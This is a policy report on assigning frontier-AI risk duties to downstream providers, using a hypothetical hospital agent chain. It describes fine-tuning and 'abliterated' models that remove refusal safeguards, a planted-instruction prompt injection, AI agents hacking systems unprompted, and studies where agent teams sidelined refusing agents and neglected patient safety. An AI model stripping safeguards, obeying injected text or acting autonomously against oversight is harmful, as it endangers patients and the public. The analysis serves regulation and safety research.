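# Choosing which downstream AI providers should answer for frontier risks

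## Who builds on frontier models and which risks are at stake

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable ones, called frontier models. Far more companies take a finished model, sometimes alter it, and sell something that runs on it, such as a legal research tool or a customer-service agent. The European Union (in 2024) and California (in 2025) passed laws meant partly to keep the most capable models from contributing to very large harms. Both put the duties for preventing such harms mainly on the companies that train the models. Lawmakers have only begun to decide which of the other companies, if any, should share these duties.

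The literature uses the following terms loosely, so this report defines them. The upstream developer is the company that trained the original model. A downstream provider is anyone who builds or offers a product or service on another company's foundation model, with or without changing the model. A downstream provider that changes the model is a modifier. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work without supplying it to others.

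### One product, five organisations

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts through other software) to discharge patients. The agent reads the patient's record, drafts the letter to the family doctor, orders follow-up tests and books the appointments. Five organisations are involved.

| Who | Role | What it controls | What it can normally see |
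|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Cloud provider and model host | Data centres, the running copy of the model, customer accounts | Traffic on its servers, so far as its contracts allow |
| Birch | Upstream developer | Training data, model design, built-in safeguards, terms of release | Its own test results; customers' use only on some routes |
| Cedar | Modifier | The medical data and the further training | Its own data and tests, not Birch's training data |
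| Dogwood | Product builder | Tools, instructions, memory, approval steps | How the product runs, not how the model arrives at an answer |
| Elm Hospital | Deployer | Which wards use the agent, which records it can open, who signs off | Staff, patients and results |
| Elm's doctors | Users | What they ask for and what they accept | The output on the screen |

Alder holds two roles, which is common. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of some 9,700 organisations. It defines one organisation as upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, so a company can be upstream of one firm and downstream of another. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot operator. A regulator who writes a duty for "the host" is therefore regulating a role, and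 a single company will often hold several.

Birch decides what goes into the model and adds safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from doing dangerous things or helping with them. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and others are placed around it, such as a filter that blocks those requests before they reach it. Birch knows more than anyone else about where its model fails, but it knows much less about what other people do with the model.

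How much OpenAI can find out depends on the route the traffic takes. It logs what customers send through its own interface, by default for up to 30 days, to catch misuse. Approved customers can have their content left out of those logs, but they then become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules. Medical customers are especially likely to have this arrangement. As of January, OpenAI (2026) accepted US health data only on accounts with reduced logging. It has since added other options, including encrypted logs that automated checks can process but staff read only when the law requires it.

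If a cloud host runs the model, the upstream developer may see no customer content. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see logs, prompts or answers there. AWS may run automatic classifiers over the traffic, even for models that customers have trained further, and can suspend customers who break the rules and do not cooperate. Under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also share anonymised statistics with the developer.

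These arrangements can change within months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, customers who wanted the model on Bedrock had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. Under the current terms, described in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps this content for up to 30 days and may review it, but Anthropic does not receive it. Anthropic could therefore have met a legal duty to check Bedrock traffic for signs of misuse under the June terms, but today it would need a new contract or have to rely on AWS.

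Cedar fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it further, usually on much less data than the original training used. It might use a hundred thousand old discharge letters. Companies often fine-tune models on the upstream developer's machines. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the work as co-creation, in which the upstream company supplies the model and computing power and the downstream firm supplies data and expertise. Cedar chooses the examples and can test the result, but it does not know the model's history.

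Dogwood writes scaffolding, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or several working copies so that it can act as an agent. Dogwood therefore decides whether the agent can place an order in the hospital's systems or only suggest one, and whether a doctor has to approve it. It does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Writers on regulation classify this work differently. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts scaffolding as a modification, alongside fine-tuning. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) separates the fine-tuner, who may become the provider of a new model, from the integrator, who builds a system around a model and decides what the system is for. Dogwood is an integrator in that scheme.

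Elm decides who uses the agent and whether a person checks the result, and Birch cannot put a supervising doctor on a ward from a distance. Elm's doctors know best what they need the agent to do, but they may not know about a weakness that Birch found in testing a year earlier.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no single actor in such a chain has a complete picture. A risk can stay hidden from the organisation that finally uses the system for several reasons. Companies keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come only from the combination of different companies' changes, which is especially difficult for a regulator. Suppose Cedar's fine-tuning leaves the model slightly more inclined to follow instructions it finds in documents, and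 Dogwood gives it access to the ordering system. Each change might pass its own company's tests, but together they could allow a sentence planted in a scanned letter to trigger an order for drugs.

Real products show the same split. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, used public information to document 30 prominent agents. One of them, Breeze, from the business-software company HubSpot, runs on OpenAI's models and lets customers set up agents by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers have no way to inspect how the underlying model behaves. With ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffolding and can see how people use the product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) states more generally that each actor can usually see and control only the components it manages itself.

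Documentation closes part of the gap. Teichmann explains that the EU's AI Act requires the upstream developer to document its model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it, and requires the integrator of a high-risk system to write instructions for the deployer. This helps with what Birch already knows, but does little for a fault that appears only once Cedar's model is combined with Dogwood's tools.

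### Access through an interface and open weights

Cedar could have gained access to Birch's model in two ways. An interface (an API) would let Cedar send requests to servers that Birch or Alder runs and get answers back. The model's weights (its parameters) never leave those servers. Whoever runs the servers can filter requests, restrict fine-tuning, and close Cedar's account.

If Birch had published an open-weight model, anyone could download it, run it on their own machines and change it. Birch would have no accounts to close, and filters on its servers would not affect copies running elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to judge an open-weight model by the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. The paper puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so the concern applies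 to capable models too.

Open weights also have some benefits for a regulator. Williams and colleagues note that a modifier who holds the weights may be better able to find and fix the risks of its own changes than one who works through an interface. Publishing the weights thus takes control away from Birch and gives Cedar some of that control and a better view of the model, though Cedar may lack the skill or the wish to use them.

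### What counts as a frontier risk

A frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways that nobody can effectively stop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not show that the models would provide such help. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, as security analyses by AI companies indicate that malicious actors, some linked to states, already use AI tools in their operations. Reed and colleagues also cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* of an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself.

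For a law, "very large harm" is too vague. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, has an exact definition of what it calls catastrophic risk, and AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the wording. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must come from something that a frontier developer does with a frontier model, namely developing, storing, using or deploying it. The feared result must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and it must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

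- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded risks from lawful federal government activity and from information already public in much the same form outside foundation models. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm.

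California's law counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm is large enough and also has one of the listed causes. The summary in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists these conditions side by side, as if any one were enough, which would extend the law much further than it reaches. Suppose the discharge agent suggests wrong doses and sixty patients come to serious harm over a year. Negligence law may well apply, but this is not a catastrophic risk in California's sense, because the harm did not come from a single incident and dosing errors are not a listed cause.

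Now suppose that the agent, running overnight with nobody watching, breaks into a supplier's network and disables equipment in several hospitals at once, and that more than 50 patients die or suffer serious injuries. That is the kind of event the definition describes. Birch made the model, Dogwood gave it network access, and Elm chose to leave it unattended. Yet the definition turns on Birch's conduct alone. "Deploy" in the statute means handing the model to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, so whatever Cedar and Dogwood do next enters the definition as a consequence of Birch's release. (The word has nothing to do with a deployer like Elm.)

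### Duties before harm and liability after it

An accountable actor is a person or company that a regulator places under enforceable duties before any harm occurs. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that fails to meet its reporting obligations or makes misleading statements faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*), even if nobody has been hurt.

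Liability arises after someone has suffered harm, when a court decides who must pay for it. Much of this is tort law, the law of civil wrongs, where the outcome often depends on what a company could have foreseen and what precautions it took. A company can face either kind of responsibility without the other. Birch could be fined for failing to publish its plan in a year when its model harmed no one. A patient could sue Cedar even if it had no duties under SB 53.

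Lawmakers treat liability for harm and duties set in advance as separate choices. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, drew criticism for creating new liability for harm caused by AI, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 relies on publication and reporting instead. Frontier risks also give lawmakers a practical reason to set duties in advance. A start-up with a few million dollars in the bank cannot pay for a billion dollars of damage, so the threat of liability may not change its behaviour much.

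### Why the first laws began upstream

The case for starting with companies like Birch is strong. They are few, and Williams and colleagues call them a sensible starting point because they generally have the resources to take effective measures. They are also easy to identify by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers know this figure before release, and both the EU and California use it to identify the models that concern them most. California adds a test of company revenue for its heavier duties. Rules for just three upstream companies would also cover the models behind almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, since those agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

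However, rules that cover a model do not necessarily cover the products built on it. Williams and colleagues give the example of an upstream developer that trains its model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a downstream company that overrides this training. An upstream developer like Birch could comply with the law and still have its safeguard removed. Birch also cannot foresee every change that thousands of other companies might make. But duties on all of those companies would fall mostly on firms whose products add nothing to frontier risk, and the cost would be hardest on small firms.

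In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature said it aimed to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that these companies' foundation models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The findings do not mention companies like Cedar and Dogwood, which have no foundation model of their own and sell Birch's after retraining it or adding tools.

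## Counting and identifying downstream providers

A regulator that wants to place duties on companies like Cedar and Dogwood would first need their names, and nobody has a full list. Birch knows its direct customers and Alder knows its account holders, but a modifier working from downloaded weights may never have told anyone what it is doing. Companies publish counts, often because a large number is good for business, and these give a rough idea of scale but not the number of providers.

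### How large the population is

The early figures are now mostly out of date. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets organisations use and modify OpenAI's models, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. In early 2025, Hugging Face, a company that runs the main public library of open-weight models, hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. Williams and colleagues estimated that there were thousands of downstream developers and expected the number to grow rapidly, partly because modifying a model costs far less than training one.

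The library has more than tripled since then. In late October 2026, the counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn review, reports 1.5 million Spaces, which are applications that run on Hugging Face's own site. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports that the number of public model repositories (the folders that hold a model's files) rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, an average of about 2,500 a day.

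Closed models also have a growing customer base. In November 2025, OpenAI announced in *1 million business customers* that more than a million organisations were paying it directly for business use. It now reports more than two million, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Names Dali Rajic Chief Revenue Officer*.

By the summer of 2026, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Models with fewer than a billion parameters accounted for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion, which include the most capable open models, for about 1%. Lambert and Brand (2026) describe a small upstream group of about 1,500 mainline open models, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, as the foundation for the rest.

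A regulator concerned only with frontier risks could probably exclude most of the three million models, starting with the very small ones. Excluding models with few downloads would be less safe, because an attacker needs only one copy.

### Why the counts do not add up to a number of providers

Counts of downstream models vary widely, even for a single model family. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most common starting point for other people's open models. In March, Hugging Face (2026) put the number of Qwen derivatives, meaning models built from Qwen models, at more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, put the number at 151,448. In the same month, Alibaba gave a figure of more than 300,000, as Fortune (2026) reported.

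These figures could all be correct, because analysts may attribute the same model to different sources. The summer report lists Unsloth, a community account that republishes models in versions that are easier to run or fine-tune, as the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google. If Unsloth republishes a Qwen model and Cedar then fine-tunes that copy, one analyst may count Cedar's model under Qwen and another under Unsloth.

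Many derivatives also involve very little change. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same report, gives 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models locally. Alibaba's Qwen team made only 54 of them. The people who made the rest are modifiers only in the loosest sense, if at all.

Download totals don't show how many users a model has, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. One small model for comparing pieces of text had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Totals from different reports may also not be comparable. In Hugging Face's spring report, about half its models had fewer than 200 downloads, compared with 85.6% in the summer report. Even if nobody had downloaded any of the models added in between, the share could have risen only to about two thirds, so the two reports almost certainly counted differently.

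Combining counts of models, accounts and companies makes the trouble worse. Suppose Cedar buys access to Birch's model directly, while Dogwood buys it through Alder's cloud. Cedar also publishes twelve file sizes of a small open model that reads doctors' handwriting. Elm pays Birch for a chatbot for its office staff.

| Published count | Cedar | Dogwood | Elm Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's business customers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
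| Alder's cloud accounts | 3 (development, testing, sales) | 2 | 0 |
| Models in the public library | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The table adds up to 19, but it contains only two downstream providers, since Elm is a deployer. OpenAI's figure of two million businesses has the same problem. When OpenAI announced the first million, it counted every organisation that paid for ChatGPT at work or for its developer platform, so the total mixes hospitals that use a chatbot with firms that build products.

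Adding the counts can also give too low a number. The AI Wire reports Hugging Face's caution that its data do not cover API use or private deployments. A bank that downloaded a model once, retrained it and offered the result to millions of customers would appear in the library's figures as one download.

### Registers of providers, models and agents

The most direct way to find downstream providers is to require them to identify themselves. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to register if they plan to modify a foundation model using more than a set amount of training compute. In their fuller proposal, registered companies would tell the authority which model they had modified, what they had changed and how they intended to use the result. From Cedar's entry, a regulator would learn that a retrained version of Birch's model writes discharge letters, and whom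 to contact about it. This light duty could also help lawmakers decide whether they need heavier ones.

Filling in one form takes Cedar little work. The total work depends on how many models the register covers. A register of every public model would have to take in around 2,500 new entries a day, and reviewing them would add more work. Enforcing registration is harder, because Williams and colleagues expect that some companies would ignore rules on downstream developers if they thought the authority was unlikely to act. Someone who modifies a model to misuse it has even less reason to register.

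Many modifiers are also not companies. Independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, according to Hugging Face, which used download histories from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a paper covering 851,000 models. Much of these developers' work is compressing, adapting and republishing other people's models. About half of all downloads are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country, so a national authority would often not know whether its law applied to them.

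Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, approaches registration from the other end of the chain. The proposal, which Hadfield first made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, is for a national register of the most advanced models. A developer that wanted to deploy such a model in the country would have to disclose:

- the training compute, the amount of training data and the number of parameters;
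- the nature and sources of the data;
- the tests it had run;
- what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks.

The model would not have to pass any test. The government would keep the disclosures confidential, because their purpose is to let it understand the technology before deciding how to regulate it. Hadfield and two co-authors suggested setting the threshold just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest available model, and raising it as models grew. They meant the threshold to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, not to estimate where danger begins.

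Hadfield would make customers responsible for part of the enforcement. Employers in many countries face penalties if they do not check that a new employee may legally work there. Similarly, commercial buyers of a model or its services would face penalties if they did not check that the model was registered. Cedar, Dogwood and Elm would all have to check Birch's model, so Birch would have to register to sell it, even if it were a foreign company. The state would not have to inspect every customer.

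The check could also serve as an off-switch. If the government discovered a serious danger and suspended Birch's registration, commercial customers would have to stop using the model. For them to stop quickly, their software might need to check the register every time it sent the model a request.

This scheme applies to downstream companies but may not identify them. The government would learn about Birch's model, but it would learn the names of Cedar and Dogwood only if it kept a record of who had checked the register. Cedar's retrained version would need its own entry only if the law treated it as a new model.

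Open weights leave a larger gap. Hadfield does not settle whether a business that downloads a model for internal use should have to check the register, but adds that open-weight models were then considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell below the proposed threshold. That reason no longer holds, because in 2026 the largest open models from Chinese laboratories have had up to 2.78 trillion parameters, and the best open models are only months behind the closed ones. A register of frontier models that left out downloaded copies would now miss some of the users who matter most.

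Hadfield also proposes a register of AI agents, for a different purpose. Suppose the discharge agent orders a test from an outside laboratory and nobody pays. The laboratory needs to know whom to sue, and the agent's messages may not make clear whether Dogwood or Elm is behind it. Under the proposal, each agent would have a public and lasting identity that led to an accountable person or business. Companies that dealt with the agent would have to check its registration, and the authority could revoke it if the agent broke the law. (Hadfield also considers agents that could own property and be sued in their own name, which would need a register as well.)

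The agent register may be the more useful of the two for a regulator looking for downstream providers. It would list products at the point where they act on other people, including products whose makers never changed the model's weights. But it would miss a modified model that someone uses privately to plan an attack, because no honest business would be dealing with the model and able to check it.

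Hadfield notes that the United States has no registration regime specific to AI, while China has registers for algorithms and chatbots. A list of chatbots is closer to a list of downstream providers than a list of models is. A regulator could use it to identify the upstream developer only if each entry named the underlying model.

### Customer checks by upstream developers

Companies can also gather information at the point of sale. The EU already requires this for explosives precursors, chemicals such as ammonium nitrate that have ordinary uses but can also be used to make bombs. Under the rules Williams and colleagues describe, a supplier must verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and obtain documents, such as a licence, before the sale. It must also report suspicious transactions and unusually large purchases. Because suppliers make these checks, the state does not have to investigate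 every farmer who wants fertiliser.

An equivalent rule for AI would require Birch to check Cedar before letting it fine-tune the model. Williams and colleagues suggest that the upstream developer might have to refuse a customer based in a rogue state, or one that had broken the rules when modifying an earlier model. Lawmakers could limit the checks to larger modifications, such as fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute. Birch would learn Cedar's legal name, location and stated purpose. If Cedar trains on Birch's machines and their contract allows it, Birch could also compare that purpose with the training data. For example, a customer who claimed to be writing discharge letters but uploaded papers on nerve agents would need to explain the mismatch.

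This requires little of the regulator, since upstream developers and their customers do the work. Small customers may suffer most. If a developer risks a penalty for approving the wrong company and loses little by refusing a small one, it may refuse small customers whose backgrounds are slow to check. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that upstream duties in general could encourage developers to be too restrictive.

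Several kinds of customer would escape the check. If Dogwood buys access through Alder, Birch may not know that Dogwood exists, so the duty would have to cover cloud companies that resell models. A customer that Birch has banned can also apply to a rival. Williams and colleagues point out that a rule against past offenders would need some kind of central register. That register would need to name only those who had broken the rules, so it could be much shorter than a list of all modifiers. Companies would also need a way to challenge their listing.

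The comparison with chemicals also has limits. A large order of ammonium nitrate is suspicious because a large bomb needs a lot of it. Order size is a weaker warning sign with AI because a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove safeguards. A buyer also uses up a chemical, but can copy a model's weights without limit. Once Birch has published the weights, there is no sale at which anyone has to show a licence.

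### Records held by hosting and cloud companies

Hosting companies already keep some of the records a regulator would want. Public model libraries such as Hugging Face are the easiest place to start. On Hugging Face, anyone can see which account published a model, when the account last updated it, how many people or programs have downloaded it and, often, which model it came from.

Some modifiers advertise their changes in the model's name. Of the 30 models on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list in late October, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Hobbyists use "abliterated" for a model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Two of the four, one of them an image generator, each showed more than 1.7 million downloads. A regulator could find these models in a few minutes, but would still have to determine whether any were capable enough to add to frontier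 risk.

A modifier who wants to avoid attention can give the model a less conspicuous name. The uploader usually supplies the information about a model's origins and can leave it out. The account name does not have to be a legal name either. To identify the person or company behind it, the regulator would have to ask Hugging Face for its account data, which may be only an email address.

Cloud companies such as AWS can identify their customers more easily because they bill them. They can see how much computing power a customer uses, and they may be able to tell whether it is training a model or only running one. Contracts determine what else they may look at, as Bedrock's changing terms show. Requiring them to hand over more information would raise questions about patients' data and trade secrets, and it might push some customers to hosts in other countries.

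Larger stores of identity data would also need stronger protection. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face suffered a sustained intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, which the company calls the first known case of its kind.

Hosting records also become less informative as programs make up more of the visitors. Coding agents now search the library and download models themselves. In Hugging Face's data on agent usage, "unknown" agents accounted for more than a third of this traffic in June and nearly a quarter in July. The records could show a regulator that a program had downloaded a model, but not which company had sent it. Hadfield's agent identities would help if libraries required them.

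Cloud records don't cover people who run models on their own hardware. This used to be a small concern for the largest models, because they needed a data centre. The GGUF format and llama.cpp, the software that commonly runs it, now support models of up to roughly 2.8 trillion parameters, although few people own machines that can run a model that large well. The number of repositories labelled as GGUF grew by 464% over the seven months covered by the summer report.

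### Records of suppliers and customers

EU food law avoids the need for a central list of everyone in the supply chain. Williams and colleagues explain that under its "one step back, one step forward" rule, each business must be able to identify who supplied it with a food product and which businesses it supplied. If an ingredient turns out to be contaminated, the authorities can follow the records back to its source and then forward to every product that contains it. The supplier often has to start a recall.

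For the discharge agent, Dogwood's records would name Cedar as the supplier of the model and Elm as a customer. Cedar's records would name the exact version of Birch's model it used, describe the changes it made, and list Dogwood among its customers. Suppose the agent at Elm starts obeying instructions hidden in scanned letters. The regulator asks Elm who supplied the agent, then asks Dogwood who supplied the model, and finds that Cedar's fine-tuning was part of the cause. It can then use Cedar's customer records to find six other product builders that use the same model, and warn them before the problem affects their customers.

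Neither a register of models nor Birch's customer checks would identify those six companies. The records also cover firms of every size with modest effort, because each company writes down only what it should already know from its own contracts. But if Birch changes its model without changing the name, Cedar's entry no longer identifies which version Cedar used, so Williams and colleagues recommend, as voluntary guidance, that upstream developers adopt clear versioning.

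Tracing is slow because the regulator has to go from one company to the next, and one missing record can stop it. It suits a recall better than a cyberattack that is over in an hour. It also doesn't show the total number of downstream providers, because the regulator looks up only the chains it has a reason to follow. When developers have merged two or more models into one, the regulator has to trace each of the original models.

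Companies may also prefer not to name their suppliers publicly. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model without disclosing which model it was built on. Records like those used in the food industry could partly address this concern, because companies would keep them private and show them only to the regulator.

With open weights, only half of the rule works. Cedar can record which model it downloaded, where and on what date, so a regulator that has found Cedar can still trace the model to Birch. But Birch cannot record everyone who took a copy. A library could ask people to identify themselves before each download, but it could not track copies they passed on. If a published model proved to have a dangerous flaw, the regulator could contact the modifiers that the library had recorded. It would have to issue a public warning for the rest, which would work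 only for those who knew which model they had started from and were willing to act.

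## Establishing which downstream choices add risk

A regulator that knows who the downstream providers are still has to work out which of them add to frontier risk. Most of Cedar's and Dogwood's decisions, such as how to word a discharge letter, have nothing to do with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The choices that add risk are those that weaken the system's safeguards, make the system more capable, or give it more access, autonomy or users.

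One change can involve more than one of these routes. A web browser lets the discharge agent look up drug interactions, but it also gives the agent a way out of the hospital's network. Considering the three routes separately still helps, because the evidence differs for each, as does the chance that the provider would notice.

### Weakened safeguards

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its parameters, and later training can change the same parameters again. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it. Cedar would probably not notice, because it would check that the model writes accurate letters, and a model can do that while refusing fewer dangerous requests than before. Cedar would have to test refusals before and after its own training, which a medical software firm has little reason to do unless someone asks it to.

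A company that removes safeguards on purpose knows it has done so, but safeguards around the model, such as filters, are easier to overlook. If Cedar works from downloaded weights, it has to build its own filters or go without them.

Dogwood can make a system behave less safely without changing the model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. The teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, some agents refused to help with a harmful proposal, but the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the refusal rarely appeared in the final document. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the difference in ethics, however. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team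 on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers left refusals out.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause by using five of Anthropic's Claude models to compare one agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work and eight coders each wrote a part. In one task the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

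No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them means treating at least 27 people, and even if the other 73 are discharged, the average cost is already $1,445. The agents therefore had to trade patients' lives against money, and the researchers ran each set-up about 30 times to see what the agents chose.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs did, which is 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, a news recommender. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, and the teams recommended more of it than single agents did. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this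 task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Dogwood could therefore learn little from Birch's tests of a single agent about how a team of nine would behave, and a good result for the team on one task would not show that it would do well on another.

The researchers attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams mostly kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's average lead fell from 24 points to 4. On the news task the link was much weaker, and it held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

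This statistical link could have other explanations, but the researchers also tested what happened when they changed who was responsible. They had the manager name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and write a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis task, teams then did as well as single agents. On the news task, the change closed most of the gap, though teams running Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points lower. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Dogwood could easily make the mistake of relying on such reviews, since a second agent that checks the first one's work looks like a safeguard.

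The experiment is limited evidence about frontier risk because missed sepsis and misinformation are not frontier risks, the researchers tested only Claude models, and they made the goals conflict on purpose. But it does show that whoever assembles a system can change how safely it behaves, even when the model and the task stay the same.

Other scaffolds make less difference. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored tests on six models, both directly and inside each of three scaffolds. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the scaffolds, one of them a multi-agent design, changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that drop may come from the measurement, because splitting a multiple-choice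 question often removed the answers to choose from. The effect also varied widely between models. On sycophancy, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because Gringras's tests are short questions, while the sepsis task required taking charge of a whole program. Either way, Dogwood would notice a loss of safety only if it tested its finished product with the model it uses.

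### Added capability

Downstream providers mostly modify models to make them better at something, and the improvement can also help someone cause harm. A security firm that fine-tunes a model to find flaws in its clients' software has also made a better tool for attackers. The firm will notice this improvement because its customers pay for it, but it may miss improvements in abilities it never tested.

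*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools or building an agent around it, and tries to measure their gains. The techniques had been tested on different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which made the scores hard to compare, so the paper converts them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and an unimproved model would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′ divided by C.

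Toolformer, for example, is a version of GPT-J trained further to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20 times as much. Because Toolformer did better than GPT-3 and didn't just match it, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. The extra training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of GPT-J's original training compute.

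The gain varied by test. On question answering, the comparison showed only that the gain was more than 7. On translation there was no significant gain, although one of Toolformer's tools was a translator. GPT-3 also belongs to a different model family, so some of the difference may not come from the tools.

| Technique | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use, compared with before |
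|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Five tools, including a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Same |
| WebGPT | A web browser | Over 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Same |
| Chain of thought | Examples that prompt step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS | An agent that tries several actions and learns from failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
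| Verification | A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These are rough estimates based on other people's results, not on new experiments. A technique worth twenty times the training compute on arithmetic also does not make a model as useful overall as that much extra compute would. But the low cost matters to a regulator because many more companies can improve a frontier model than can train one. High running costs offer limited protection, since someone who wants to do a dangerous task once can afford 80 times the usual price.

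Upstream developers have since built some of these techniques into their own models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain from this approach at around 10, with estimates from 1 to 100 across models and tests. For the Claude models it examined, about half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model reason for longer. These figures are uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess which earlier models the newer ones came from.

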